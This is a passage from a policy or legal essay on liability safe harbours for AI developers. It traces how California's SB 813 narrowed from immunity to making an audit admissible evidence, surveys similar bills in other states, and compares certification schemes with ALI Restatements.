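Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a certifier's licence, which would end protection for every developer it had certified, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the penalty might be too severe to use, because revoking the largest certifier's licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious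 misconduct.

California's SB 813 began as a more generous version of this idea. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have been a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, not just claims over misuse, unless the developer's misconduct was intentional. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier, though it is a non-profit that takes no corporate donations. The state's Chamber of Commerce and claimants' lawyers both opposed the bill. The committee's staff objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and makes injured people bear losses they are not responsible for.

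Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill stalled that year. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive texts, which show how far the protection shrank.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect on the visitor's suit if a certifier had approved the developer's model |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | She loses, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| A later draft | The jury presumes that the developer took reasonable care, and she must rebut this |
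| Law signed on 9 September 2026 | The jury may treat an audit as evidence |

The middle version's presumption of care would have changed less than it seems to, because a claimant in a negligence case already has to prove that the developer was careless. The presumption would have mattered more in a state that adopted Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone.

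The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that meets the law's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm. That is close to how courts already treat compliance with a standard. Amendments in August 2026 had also removed a state commission and state-written safety standards, changes that the software trade association BSA welcomed. BSA still opposed the bill and a companion law that creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, while OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

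Other states have been cautious too. Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot scheme in May 2026 with up to five certifiers, and Fathom reports that certified companies would gain "evidentiary support" in private suits. Virginia ordered a study. Bills in Ohio (*H. B. No. 628*) and Minnesota would license certifiers. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further. It would have protected developers who published safety protocols from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed it, but experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. None of the laws passed so far gives developers the safe harbour Ball proposed.

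That safe harbour would give developers certainty in advance, which no Restatement can. A certified developer would know when it released a model that a misuse claim would fail unless its conduct had been gravely wrong, whereas a developer that fully followed an ALI text would still have to wait for a jury to decide whether it had been careful enough. A court could in theory make compliance with the text conclusive, but it would have to abandon the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, and its decision would bind only one state. Certifiers could also update their standards every year.

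But the scheme needs a statute, and California's legislature removed the protection before it passed one. A single court can adopt a Restatement or a set of Principles without legislation. The two approaches could also work together. California judges will have to decide how much weight an audit deserves, and an ALI text could list what to consider: who paid the auditor, how old the audit is, and whether the auditor tested for the behaviour that caused the injury.
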